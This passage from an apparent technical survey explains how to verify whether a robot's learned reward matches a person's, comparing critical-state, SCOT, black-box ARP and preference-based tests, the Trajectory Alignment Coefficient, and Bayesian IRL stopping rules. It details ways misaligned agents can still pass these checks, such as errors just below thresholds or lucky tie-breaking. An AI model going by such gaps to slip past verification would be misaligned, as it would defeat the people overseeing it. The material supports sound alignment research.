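|---|---|---|
| Grey (top middle) | left | 3.31 |
| Bottom middle | left | 2.55 |
| Top right | down | 1.97 |
| Bottom left | up | 0.79 |
| Bottom right | left | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 2, the tester asks about the grey cell and the bottom middle cell. A robot with weights of −1 for white and −2 for grey passes, because it leaves the grey cell at once and would not step into it from below. But when it starts in the top right corner, it cuts across the grey cell, a loss of 6.71 for the human.

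The formula misses this because it averages over all the wrong actions, and two of the three wrong actions in that corner only waste a step against a wall. A more basic problem is that the size of a loss doesn't indicate which mistaken rewards a question can expose. Nearly any sensible robot will leave the grey cell, so the state with the largest loss on the grid is also one of the least informative. Lowering the threshold to 1 adds the top right corner and exposes the robot's mistaken reward. Lowering it to 0.5 adds every cell, which saves no questions. No rule exists for choosing $t$ in advance, and $t$, like the tolerance ε, depends on the scale of the human's numbers.

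### Turning demonstrations into questions

Brown and Niekum designed the set cover optimal teaching (SCOT) algorithm to choose short sets of teaching demonstrations. It selects states based on what they reveal about the reward function. A tester can turn the same demonstrations into a test by withholding the actions and asking the robot to supply them.

1. The tester computes the inequalities for the human's policy and prunes them.
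2. She simulates many demonstrations of the human's policy from different starting states.
3. For each demonstration, she works out which inequalities on the list it covers, by comparing each demonstrated action with every alternative in its state.
4. She picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities, crosses those off the list, and repeats until none remain.
5. She asks the robot for its action in every state along the chosen demonstrations and fails it if any answer is wrong.

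On the small grid, the pruned list has two inequalities. A single demonstration that starts in the top right corner and goes around the grey cell covers both, so SCOT selects it and stops. This demonstration yields four questions, one for each white cell except the exit. The robot that cuts across the grey cell fails the first question.

In a task with finitely many states, the procedure always ends, because each right action contributes finitely many comparisons and the list is exhausted once every right action has appeared. In a continuous task, the tester can cover only the inequalities that her simulated demonstrations contain. Brown and Niekum also describe the greedy choice in step 4 as a $(1 - 1/e)$-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations, but that constant usually describes coverage. It guarantees that a fixed number of greedy picks covers at least 63% as many inequalities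 as the best set of the same size. The standard bound for covering the whole list is weaker. With $m$ inequalities, greedy selection may need up to $1 + \ln m$ times the minimum number of demonstrations, or about 3.3 times for ten inequalities.

Asking about a whole demonstration looks wasteful when only some of its states produce useful inequalities, but it has an advantage. Suppose the robot is rational with a linear reward, each action has one possible outcome, and the demonstration runs to the end of the task. If the robot gives the human's action $a$ in every state along the way, then the human's route is also optimal for the robot from each of those states. For any alternative $b$,

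$$w' \cdot \mu^{\pi^*}(s,a) = Q^*_{R'}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q^*_{R'}(s,b) \ \ge\ w' \cdot \mu^{\pi^*}(s,b).$$

The equality holds because the robot's best plan after $a$ is the human's plan. The first inequality holds because the robot chose $a$, and the second because the robot's best plan after $b$ is worth at least as much to it as the human's plan. So the robot's weights satisfy each inequality that the demonstration covers, apart from possible ties. For rational robots in such tasks, SCOT is very close to an exact test, even though it uses only the robot's actions.

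### One question for each inequality

The third heuristic, the black-box ARP test, needs the fewest questions. The tester computes the inequalities of the aligned reward polytope and prunes them as before. Each remaining inequality came from comparing a right action with a wrong one in a particular state, so she asks the robot what it does in that state. On the small grid this gives two questions, one about the top right corner and one about any cell that produces the inequality against lingering on white, such as the bottom left.

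With so few questions, the robot's reasons for its answers matter. The inequality assumes that the robot follows the human's policy after its first action, but the robot's answer shows only which action it prefers given what it plans to do next.

Deleting duplicate inequalities can let a robot with the wrong objective pass the test. Suppose a robot can turn left or right at a junction. Turning left leads to a second junction, where it can leave or step onto a blue cell. Turning right leads down a one-way corridor to another blue cell, which takes one step longer to reach. No other cell has any features. The human dislikes blue, so she wants the robot to turn left and then leave. Both junctions produce the same inequality, that the weight for blue must be negative, so the tester deletes one of them as a duplicate. If the tester keeps only the first junction, a robot that likes blue, with a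 weight of 1, passes the test. It also turns left there, because that route reaches a blue cell sooner and is worth 0.81, while the corridor is worth 0.729. At the second junction, it then walks onto the blue cell. SCOT would have tested the second junction too, because the human's route passes through it.

A robot that is indifferent between actions can pass any test of this kind by luck, and it is more likely to do so when the test has fewer questions. On the six-cell grid, a robot with weights 0 for white and −1 for grey avoids the grey cell but has no reason to leave. If it breaks ties at random, it answers both ARP questions correctly with probability 1/12 and all four SCOT questions correctly with probability 1/144. A tester who could ask for its weights would see the zero immediately.

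| | Questions | Computing, once per human reward | Typical misaligned robot that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | One per state with a loss above $t$ | Solve the task, then average over actions in each state | One whose errors are in states just below the threshold |
| SCOT | One per state along each chosen demonstration | Solve the task, prune the inequalities, simulate demonstrations, select greedily | One that is indifferent between right and wrong actions, or errs away from the demonstrations |
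| Black-box ARP | At most one per remaining inequality | Solve the task and prune the inequalities | One that takes a right action as the first step of a wrong plan |

Pruning can require a lot of computation. A task with 10,000 states and four actions may start with 30,000 comparisons, and each one that isn't a duplicate requires solving a linear program. The critical-state test doesn't involve pruning.

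The two tests based on inequalities also assume more about the robot. They treat a few answers as evidence about its entire reward function, and so about its behaviour in untested states. But a robot that learned its policy by copying actions may have no consistent reward function, so it could answer correctly in the top right and bottom left corners of the small grid and still walk into the grey cell from below.

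### The gridworld experiments

*Value Alignment Verification* compares these heuristics with the exact tests on randomly generated gridworlds. The exact tests include one that queries the robot's reward weights and one that queries its preferences between trajectories. For each setting, the experiments use 50 random MDPs and robots with randomly drawn reward weights, and measure accuracy and the number of questions. One series varies the number of states and another varies the number of features.

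The number of questions a test needs depends largely on how it chooses them. Asking for the weights always takes one query. The preference test and the black-box ARP test grow with the number of inequalities left after pruning, so they grow mainly with the number of features and, as on the island, need not grow with the size of the map. SCOT's number of demonstrations also depends on the inequalities, but each step of a demonstration becomes a question, so longer routes mean longer tests. The critical-state test evaluates every state separately, so doubling the map while keeping the same mixture of dangerous and harmless cells roughly doubles the number of questions, even if the added ones reveal nothing new.

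The experiments measured accuracy only on misaligned robots, as one minus the false positive rate, so a test that rejected every robot would score 100%.

This omission does little harm to the three action tests when the goal is exact alignment. A robot with zero regret from every state never takes a wrong action, so it cannot fail as long as the tester accepts any of the human's best actions. The omission would be serious for a tester with a tolerance above zero, who wants to keep robots with small flaws, because a robot fails if it takes even one harmless wrong action in a tested state.

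A second limitation is that the robots have random reward functions, most of which are so badly wrong that they are easy to catch. The six-cell grid is small enough to calculate the effect. If the robot's two weights point in a random direction, it is aligned about 6% of the time. The critical-state test with a threshold of 2 then catches 93% of the misaligned robots, but aligned robots are so rare that slightly more than half of those that pass are misaligned.

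The test that scored 93% does worse on robots that have already learned something. Suppose every robot knows that white cells carry a small penalty and grey cells a larger one, and the robots differ only in how much larger they think it is. A person's demonstrations could easily leave a learner in this position. All of these robots give the right answers in the grey cell and the bottom middle cell, so the test catches none of the misaligned ones. The black-box ARP test catches all of them on this grid with the same number of questions, because it includes a question about the top right corner, where the right action depends on the size of the grey penalty. High accuracy on random rewards is therefore weak evidence of how well a test will perform on robots that are nearly right, which are the kind a buyer will usually be evaluating.

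### An independent replication

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, tried to reproduce the gridworld results in ReScience C, a journal for replications. They spent about two months rewriting the whole pipeline in Python, but they consulted the original code and asked its authors for missing details. Their results support the original claims. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports that the algorithms and heuristics achieved high accuracy with few questions and low rates of false positives and false negatives. The false negative rate is a useful addition because the original accuracy measure left it out.

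Panigrahi and Patnaik then made the reward a non-linear function of the features and gave the robot more actions. They conclude that the techniques also worked in these settings. One would hope that the tests based on inequalities could handle more actions. Each extra action adds a comparison in every state, but pruning removes the redundant ones. For example, if the robot on the six-cell grid could also stand still, the new comparisons would all duplicate those for walking into a wall, and pruning would still leave two comparisons.

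The critical-state test is more sensitive to such a change because its formula averages over all available actions. Adding standing still as a fifth option lowers the loss in the top right corner from 1.97 to 1.70, even though cutting across the grey cell is exactly as bad as before. A tester who had set her threshold at 1.8 would stop asking about the one corner that exposes the robot whose penalty for grey is too small.

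## How is a test built when the human cannot write down a reward function?

*Value Alignment Verification* describes how to turn a person's choices between trajectories into a test for any rational robot with a linear reward. An algorithm asks the person which trajectory she prefers in each of several pairs and estimates her reward weights from the answers. The tester then removes the questions that would make poor test items and asks the robot the rest. The robot passes if it gives the person's answer every time.

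### From a person's choices to a test

While it questions the person, the algorithm keeps a posterior distribution over the weights, a record of how plausible each possible set of weights is given her answers so far. It also uses this distribution to choose the next question. Brown and colleagues took their algorithm from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*. It picks the question $Q$ with the largest expected information gain,

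$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(q \mid w, Q)\right],$$

where $q$ is the answer and $H$ is its entropy. The left-hand term is the algorithm's own uncertainty about what the person will say. The right-hand term is how unsure she would be herself, averaged over the weights she might have. A good question is therefore one that she finds easy and whose answer the algorithm cannot predict.

Suppose the algorithm assigns a 50% probability to the owner minding about the laptop. If it shows her two nearly identical detours, she will choose at random whether or not she minds, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If it shows her the short route and the detour, and she picks the one that suits her 95% of the time, the left-hand term is still 1 bit but the right-hand term drops to 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

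Each answer gives an inequality that her weights must satisfy, as in the exact preference tests, and together the inequalities approximate the aligned reward polytope. The approximation also works in continuous tasks such as driving, where a tester cannot list every state and action.

The tester shortens the list of answered questions in three steps.

1. She removes duplicates. The algorithm sometimes repeats a question because it allows for mistakes in the person's answers.
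2. She drops every question whose estimated value gap, $\bar{w} \cdot (\mu(\xi_i) - \mu(\xi_j))$, is below ε. Here $\xi_i$ is the trajectory that the person preferred, $\xi_j$ is the other one, and $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the weights sampled from the posterior.
3. She removes the questions that the others make redundant, using the linear program from the exact tests.

The second step makes this a test of ε-value alignment. A robot with a small, tolerable regret may rank two nearly equal trajectories differently from the person, and it shouldn't fail for that. If each action had one possible outcome and the tester could ask about every pair, the remaining questions would catch every robot whose regret exceeded ε, because one of them would compare the person's best trajectory with the robot's choice, and the robot would get it wrong. A short list will probably not include that pair, and the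 tester only has estimates of the gaps, so a pass is evidence of alignment but not proof.

A more cautious version of the second step uses the whole posterior and keeps a question only if its gap probably exceeds ε. The rule printed in the paper keeps questions for which this probability is at least δ, but the cut-off must be $1-\delta$ to give the $1-\delta$ guarantee stated in the text. Brown and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results and used the simpler one.

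### When both trajectories are bad

The algorithm chooses questions that help it learn the person's weights, and these questions do not always separate good robots from bad ones. The exact tests compare right actions with wrong ones, but an elicitation question often compares two trajectories that are both poor by the person's standards, so the robot has to rank mistakes it would never make.

In the coffee task, the short route over the laptop is worth 3.6 to the owner and never delivering the coffee is worth 0. If the algorithm asks her to choose between these two, she picks the short route. Suppose a robot's weights for delivery and the laptop are $(10, -20)$ instead of her $(10, -5)$. It takes the detour, so its regret is zero. But it values the short route at $8.1 - 18 = -9.9$ and would rather not deliver the coffee at all, so it fails the question. A robot with a delivery weight of 10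 is aligned if its laptop weight is below −0.9, but it fails this question if that weight is −9 or lower.

Dropping questions with small gaps does not solve the problem, because two bad trajectories can differ a lot in value, as they do here, with a gap of 3.6. Brown and colleagues had this problem when they added randomly generated questions to their tests and answered them using the posterior mean. The many comparisons between poor trajectories made the tests so strict that almost no reward function passed. For future work, they suggest instead comparing trajectories that are optimal under the posterior with random worse ones, which would make the questions more like those in the exact test.

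### Tests for a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues ran the main experiment with the pipeline in a driving simulator, where each question showed two possible paths for a car near another car. A simulated person answered from hidden weights, which they drew at random and scaled to length 1. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 and 100 answers, with ε from 0 to 5, and ran the experiment ten times with new hidden weights each time. To measure a test's accuracy, they generated 100,000 reward functions scattered around the hidden one. They adjusted the spread so that, where possible, 45% to 55% of these functions were aligned and guessing would be right about half the time.

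The best tests classified every reward function correctly. One of them had only six questions, the ones left after filtering 100. Accuracy rose with the number of answers, but improved little beyond 50.

The meaning of these figures depends on how the experiment defined "aligned". Brown and colleagues ran the elicitation until they had a bank of more than 1,000 answered questions. They counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on every question in the bank that was compatible with the chosen ε, and did not measure regret. The test questions came from the same bank, so an accuracy of 100% with six questions means that six answers were enough to predict whether a robot would get the whole bank right. That is far fewer questions than the full bank, but the result doesn't show how well the robot would drive.

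This definition also hides the strictness problem, because a robot that drives perfectly but ranks two crashes differently from the simulated person counts as misaligned, and a test that rejects the robot counts as correct. Agreement on a thousand pairs does not limit the robot's regret in a traffic situation that none of the pairs contains.

### The pilot with human answers

Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot with real human preferences, which they supplied themselves. Nobody knew the true weights, so they judged alignment by eye. They generated reward functions around the posterior mean, computed an optimal trajectory for each, and labelled the reward function as aligned if the driving seemed reasonable. They call this "unjustified", because one trajectory doesn't show what happens in situations that a reasonable driver rarely gets into, and they use it only as a rough substitute.

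Accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set meant to be balanced between aligned and misaligned reward functions. The drop from 100% could come from mistakes in the human's answers or from a change in the labels, and the pilot cannot separate the two effects. A robot counted as aligned in the simulation if it matched the answers to a large bank of questions, but in the pilot it only had to produce one sensible-looking drive. A robot that drives well but whose reward function ranks bad drives unusually therefore counts as aligned in the pilot, and if the test fails it, that is a false negative.

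Raising ε removes questions from the test, so every robot that passed before still passes, and some that failed now pass too. With fixed labels, false negatives can therefore only fall and false positives can only rise. Accuracy improved at first because raising ε removed the noisiest questions, which had been failing aligned robots. It peaked at an ε of about 1. By then most aligned robots already passed, and removing more questions let through more misaligned robots than aligned ones. This peak is the best choice only if the two errors are equally bad. The laptop's owner, who worries more about false positives, would want a smaller ε.

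### A score instead of a verdict

A pass or a fail is of limited use to someone who is still designing a reward function and wants to know whether the latest change helped. For this purpose, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a reward function orders trajectories the way a person does. It applies Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, in the version that allows for ties:

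$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

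The paper illustrates this with a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, for returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, which has an expected return of $9 - 5 = 4$. The reward function therefore puts the safe drive on top, followed by the gamble, parking and the crash. A person would probably rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Of the six possible pairs, the reward function gets five right and one wrong, so

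$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{6 \times 6}} \approx 0.67.$$

With a return of −90 for a crash, the gamble and parking would tie, and the score would rise to $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$. With any lower return, the ranking would match the person's and the score would be 1.

Without the gamble, both the original reward function and one that gave a crash a return of −1 would score 1. Comparing guaranteed outcomes shows only their order. The gamble also shows how bad a crash is relative to the other outcomes, which matters for a car that has to take risks in traffic.

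Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change TAC. Potential shaping does not change it either, provided the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. TAC can be computed without writing down the correct reward function, unlike the distances researchers use to compare two known reward functions.

It does count comparisons between poor trajectories. In the coffee task, the cautious robot with weights $(10, -20)$ orders two of the three pairs as the owner does and gets one wrong, so it scores only 0.33 despite being exactly aligned. Muslimani and colleagues want this sensitivity because they are interested in robots that are still learning, which spend time behaving badly. How the reward function ranks bad behaviour affects what such a robot does while it learns.

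A person can rank only a few trajectories. In a small gridworld, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions using samples of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average Kendall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 with 12 trajectories and 0.93 with 25. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.83 means that about one pair of reward functions in twelve comes out in the wrong order. A test with 12 trajectories can distinguish a good reward function from a terrible one but is less reliable for choosing between two similar ones.

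### Does the score help people design rewards?

In the 2025 user study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions. In the task, a gridworld agent tries to spend as little time as possible hungry but cannot eat while thirsty. Each participant made choices under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with their TAC scores added, and with the scores and a chart comparing the rankings.

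Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it and 95% with both the score and the chart. Both improvements were statistically significant. Average mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and 1.83 with both. Participants took about half as long with the score alone, but the differences in time were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The measurements also left out the time it takes to produce a ranking.

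The study may overstate how useful the score is in practice. The researchers told participants that the ranking represented a domain expert's preferences, but they had generated it from the number of time steps the agent spent without hunger. They used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so the ranking contained no human error and directly indicated the right answer. The two reward functions also differed widely in 11 of the 12 pairs, where one produced agents that avoided hunger for only one or two steps out of 200 on average, while the other produced agents that did so for 30 to 52. Even so, six participants did no better than chance without the score.

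In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task and used human preferences. Another 11 practitioners had to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft lands between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see the returns their current weights gave the trajectories, and six also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights.

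These agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the score and in 20% when the designer had not ($p = 0.04$ in a one-sided test). Workload was about 30% lower in the group with the score, but participants in that group still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without the score.

With groups of five and six, the averages depend heavily on individuals. The 20% comes from four people whose agents never landed on the pad and one whose agents almost always did. The individual results also show how loosely TAC tracks success:

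| TAC of final weights | Landings on the pad | Designer saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | no |
| 0.64 | 99% | no |
| 0.62 | 100% | yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | no |
| 0.42 | 0% | yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | no |
| 0.24 | 0% | no |

A reward function with a TAC of 0.68 orders about 84% of pairs correctly, yet the agents trained on it never landed on the pad. TAC weights every pair equally, whereas training favors the trajectories with the highest return. If the reward function overrates one kind of bad trajectory, the agent may learn to produce that kind, however well the function orders the rest.

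The designer with a score of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward ignores where the spacecraft lands, which could explain the low success rate. Agents also learn slowly from a reward that comes only at the end, so the 17% may partly reflect the difficulty of training. In either case, a high TAC is no substitute for passing a verification test.

### When people answer inconsistently

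In a pass-or-fail test, a single wrong answer from the person can fail every robot that gets the question right. If 5% of the person's answers are wrong, at random, a test with six questions contains at least one mistake 26% of the time, and a test with 20 questions does 64% of the time.

Removing redundant questions can make this worse. Right answers often make one another redundant, but they can never make a wrong answer redundant, because they are all consistent with the person's true weights and a wrong answer excludes those weights. A hundred answers with five mistakes could shrink to ten that still include all five mistakes.

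The filter on value gaps gives some protection against mistaken answers because it comes earlier in the pipeline. If the person's other answers outweigh a mistake, the mean weights assign it a negative gap, and the tester drops it. If she answers the same question in two different ways, at most one version survives. The remaining questions cannot contradict one another because, for any ε above zero, a robot with the mean weights will pass. Without the filter, the test could include answers that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function agrees with all three, so every robot would fail. The filter helps least with mistakes on questions that her other answers provide little information about.

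Mistakes do less damage to TAC. If the person errs at random with probability $e$ on every pair, and there are no ties, a reward function whose score would have been $t$ gets $(1 - 2e)\,t$ on average. With an error rate of 10%, a perfect score of 1 drops to 0.8 on average. All scores shrink by the same factor, so the best reward function still tends to score highest. But a score of 0.8 could then be due to flaws in the reward function or to the person's mistakes. The definition also assumes that the person's preferences contain no cycles. On the cycle of A, B and C, no reward function can score above 0.33.

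People are more likely to err when two trajectories are nearly equal. Muslimani and colleagues prove a result that covers this case for Soft-TAC, a smooth version of TAC that a computer can maximise in order to learn a reward function. Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

$$y \cdot \tanh\left(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\right),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second, and $\tanh$ squeezes the difference into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose some reward function fits all the answers she would give without errors, and she is right more than half the time on every pair. Then, on average over unlimited data, her errors do not change which reward function is best. They make each pair count for less but never reverse its contribution.

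The theorem holds as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, while the experiments used $\alpha = 1$. The theorem also doesn't cover a person who is usually wrong about a certain kind of pair. If the owner watches the cup in the videos and never notices the laptop, she will repeat the same mistake no matter how many questions she answers.

The usual way to learn rewards from preferences is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which keeps penalising a reward function heavily for answers that it contradicts by a wide margin. Such answers have little effect under Soft-TAC. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has a single weight, four correct answers and one wrong one. Under cross-entropy, the wrong answer affects the weight about as strongly as the four correct ones together, and the weight stops growing at roughly 0.5. Under Soft-TAC, the effect of the wrong answer fades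 and the weight reaches about 2.3. Both weights give the correct order because they are positive, and their size matters only when the weight is traded off against others.

It did matter in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned the weight for progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 and an average lap time of 271 seconds, while cross-entropy gave 0.5 and 278 seconds. But the preferences came from recorded lap times, so the conflict arose from comparisons the reward function could not fit rather than from human mistakes.

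Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was less clear when the preferences came from people. In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.29$). The researchers also used ratings from six or seven people per task to compare the methods on two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. Soft-TAC did better with the arm, though not quite significantly ($p = 0.055$), and the two methods performed about equally well with the hopper.

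## How can demonstrations show whether a robot has learned enough?

A robot can reproduce every demonstration it has seen and still have the wrong reward function. On the six-cell grid, suppose the person demonstrates only from the bottom row, where she moves left to the corner and then up to the exit. If white cells have a weight of −1, her moves are optimal for any grey weight below −1. But the best route from the top right corner, which she never visited, depends on the grey weight. The robot should cut across the grey cell if the weight is above −2.54 and go around if it is lower. A robot with a grey weight of −2 matches all her moves but cuts across from that corner. If her own grey weight is −10, this leaves her 6.71 worse off than going around would.

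Whether the robot has learned enough depends on which other rewards fit the demonstrations and how much its policy would lose under them. More demonstrations from the bottom row would not expose the error, and neither would holding some of them back as a test.

### Keeping every plausible reward function

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each possible reward function a probability instead of picking one. It starts with a prior, $P(R)$, and updates it with the demonstrated actions $D$:

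$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The product describes a person who usually chooses well and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. When $\beta$ is zero she acts at random, and as it grows her choices approach optimal.

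In the coffee task, suppose the owner's delivery weight is 10 and her laptop weight is either 0 or −5. The detour is worth 0.81 less than the short route in the first case and 3.69 more in the second. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that she takes the detour 31% of the time if she doesn't mind about the laptop and 98% of the time if she does. Observing one detour therefore multiplies the odds that she minds by about 3, or by about 12 with $\beta = 3$. Tripling all her weights would have the same effect as tripling $\beta$, so researchers usually fix the length of the weight vector.

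The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so a computer draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts at one set of weights, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change depending on how probable the new weights are compared with the current ones. After many steps, the weights it has visited approximate the posterior. The method is slow because each proposal requires solving the task again to find $Q^*_R$.

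### A high percentile of the regret

Once the robot has a distribution over rewards, every policy has a distribution of regrets. Value-at-risk, a term from finance, is a high percentile of that distribution. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest number that the regret has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below.

Suppose that, on the six-cell grid, every grey weight between 0 and −10 was equally plausible at first and the person never makes mistakes. After her demonstrations from the bottom row, every weight between −1 and −10 is equally plausible. The 95th percentile of the regret is 6.31 for a robot that starts in the top right corner and cuts across the grey cell. It is 0.98 for a robot that starts there and goes around, because going around is a mistake only if the grey weight is above −2.54. If she then demonstrates going around from that corner, only weights below −2.54 remain,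 and going around has no regret under any of them.

The bound comes from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses a similar map to show how a robot can choose its policy by this measure. One demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not how much worse. Under the most likely reward, the robot's policy crossed red cells from a second starting point. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one action at a time, each time choosing the change that most reduced the 99th percentile of the regret. The resulting policy avoided the red cells.

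Brown and Niekum also compared the percentile bound with a worst-case bound. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 and the demonstrator is optimal, the robot's regret cannot exceed the largest gap between its feature totals and the demonstrator's. This bound covers even reward functions that the demonstrator's actions make very unlikely. In a driving simulator, they computed both bounds for three policies from a single demonstration, in which the demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random.

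| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bound on the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver uses the lanes differently from the demonstration, and lane features are active much more often than the collision feature. The percentile bound gets the order right because it takes into account that a person who kept steering away from other cars probably dislikes collisions.

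On 200 random gridworlds, the percentile bound from one demonstration was at least as large as the true regret in 98% of cases. An older statistical bound, by Syed and Schapire, would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight. The older bound relies on how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and needs neither a prior nor a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. The percentile bound assumes both, which partly explains why it needs fewer demonstrations.

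### When can the robot stop asking?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a rule for when a robot has seen enough. Their main definition of sufficiency uses the normalised expected value difference (nEVD):

$$\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\mathrm{rand}}_R}.$$

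The score divides the robot's regret, averaged over starting states, by the regret of a policy that chooses actions at random. A score of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and a score of 1 means it is no better than random. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the score, so a person can set a tolerance without knowing the scale of her reward weights.

A score can also exceed 1. In the coffee task, choosing between the two routes by a coin toss gives an average regret of 1.845, so the robot that always takes the short route scores $3.69 / 1.845 = 2$. The meaning of a low score depends on how bad random behaviour is. If a random policy would crash a car within seconds, a robot with a tenth of that policy's regret could still be dangerous.

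The person chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a percentile $\alpha$, usually 95%. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. It receives a demonstration and updates the posterior.
2. It finds the most probable reward function and adopts a policy that is optimal for it.
3. It draws reward functions from the posterior and computes the nEVD of its policy under each.
4. It sorts the results and picks one high enough in the list to exceed the true percentile with 95% confidence.
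5. If this number is at most $\varepsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

The other definition of sufficiency is for a robot that already has a usable policy. It asks whether the new policy improves on this baseline by a required percentage:

$$\frac{V^{\pi}_R - V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}{V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}.$$

Replacing the short route with the detour raises the value for the coffee's owner from 3.6 to 7.29, an improvement of about 102%. Since a larger number is now better, the robot uses the 5th percentile instead of the 95th and stops when this lower bound exceeds the requirement.

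As written, the formula works only if the baseline's value is positive. On the six-cell grid, where all values are negative, going around instead of cutting across raises the value from −10.81 to −4.10, but the formula gives −62%. Dividing by the baseline's absolute value corrects the sign. The percentage would still change if someone added a constant to every reward, but nEVD would not.

### Why 59 samples can be enough

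The robot knows the 95th percentile only through its samples, and a small sample could miss the worst rewards. Step 4 allows for this. Let $Z_j$ be the $j$-th smallest of $n$ independent samples of the regret. The probability that it lies above the $\alpha$ percentile $\nu_\alpha$ is the probability that at most $j-1$ samples fall below that percentile:

$$\Pr(\nu_\alpha < Z_j) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

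With 59 samples, the robot can use the largest regret as its upper bound on the 95th percentile. Each sample falls below that percentile with probability 0.95, so all 59 fall below it with probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$. The largest regret therefore exceeds the percentile with about 95.1% probability. With 58 samples the probability is 94.9%, so 59 is the smallest number that reaches 95%. With 1,000 samples, the robot can use the 962nd-smallest regret instead of the largest, which usually gives a tighter bound.

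The formula in the paper's main text gives a list position that is one too low. For 59 samples, it gives the 58th value, which exceeds the percentile only 80% of the time. The algorithm in the appendix uses the 59th.

This calculation bounds a percentile of the posterior, and the true regret lies above the 95th percentile 5% of the time even if the posterior is exactly right. The confidence level applies only to a single check, but the robot checks again after each demonstration. If the percentile stayed just above the tolerance for ten checks with fresh samples, the robot would have up to a 40% chance of stopping too early at least once. With more samples, the estimates stay closer to the true percentile, so such an error would be smaller.

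Each MCMC sample is a small change from the last or an exact repeat of it, so the samples are not independent. If 59 of them carry only as much information as six independent samples, the probability that the largest exceeds the percentile drops from 95% to about 26%. Keeping only widely spaced samples reduces the problem but takes more computation.

More samples cannot correct a wrong prior. On the six-cell grid, suppose the robot's prior excludes grey weights below −5 and the person's weight is −50. After the demonstrations from the bottom row, the 95th percentile of the regret for cutting across is 2.0, but the true regret is 42.7.

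A wrong model of the demonstrator can be just as misleading. Suppose the coffee's owner cares about the laptop but isn't paying attention to it, and takes each route five times. With $\beta = 1$ and equal prior probabilities for laptop weights of 0 and −5, the posterior odds are about 58,000 to 1 in favor of 0, which would mean she doesn't mind. The robot takes the short route, computes a 95th percentile of zero and stops asking for demonstrations.

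Brown and Niekum saw a milder version of this in their experiments. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bound remained accurate for reliability settings above 1 and up to 10. At a setting of 50, the model treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate, and the bound often fell below the true regret.

### How well the stopping rule works

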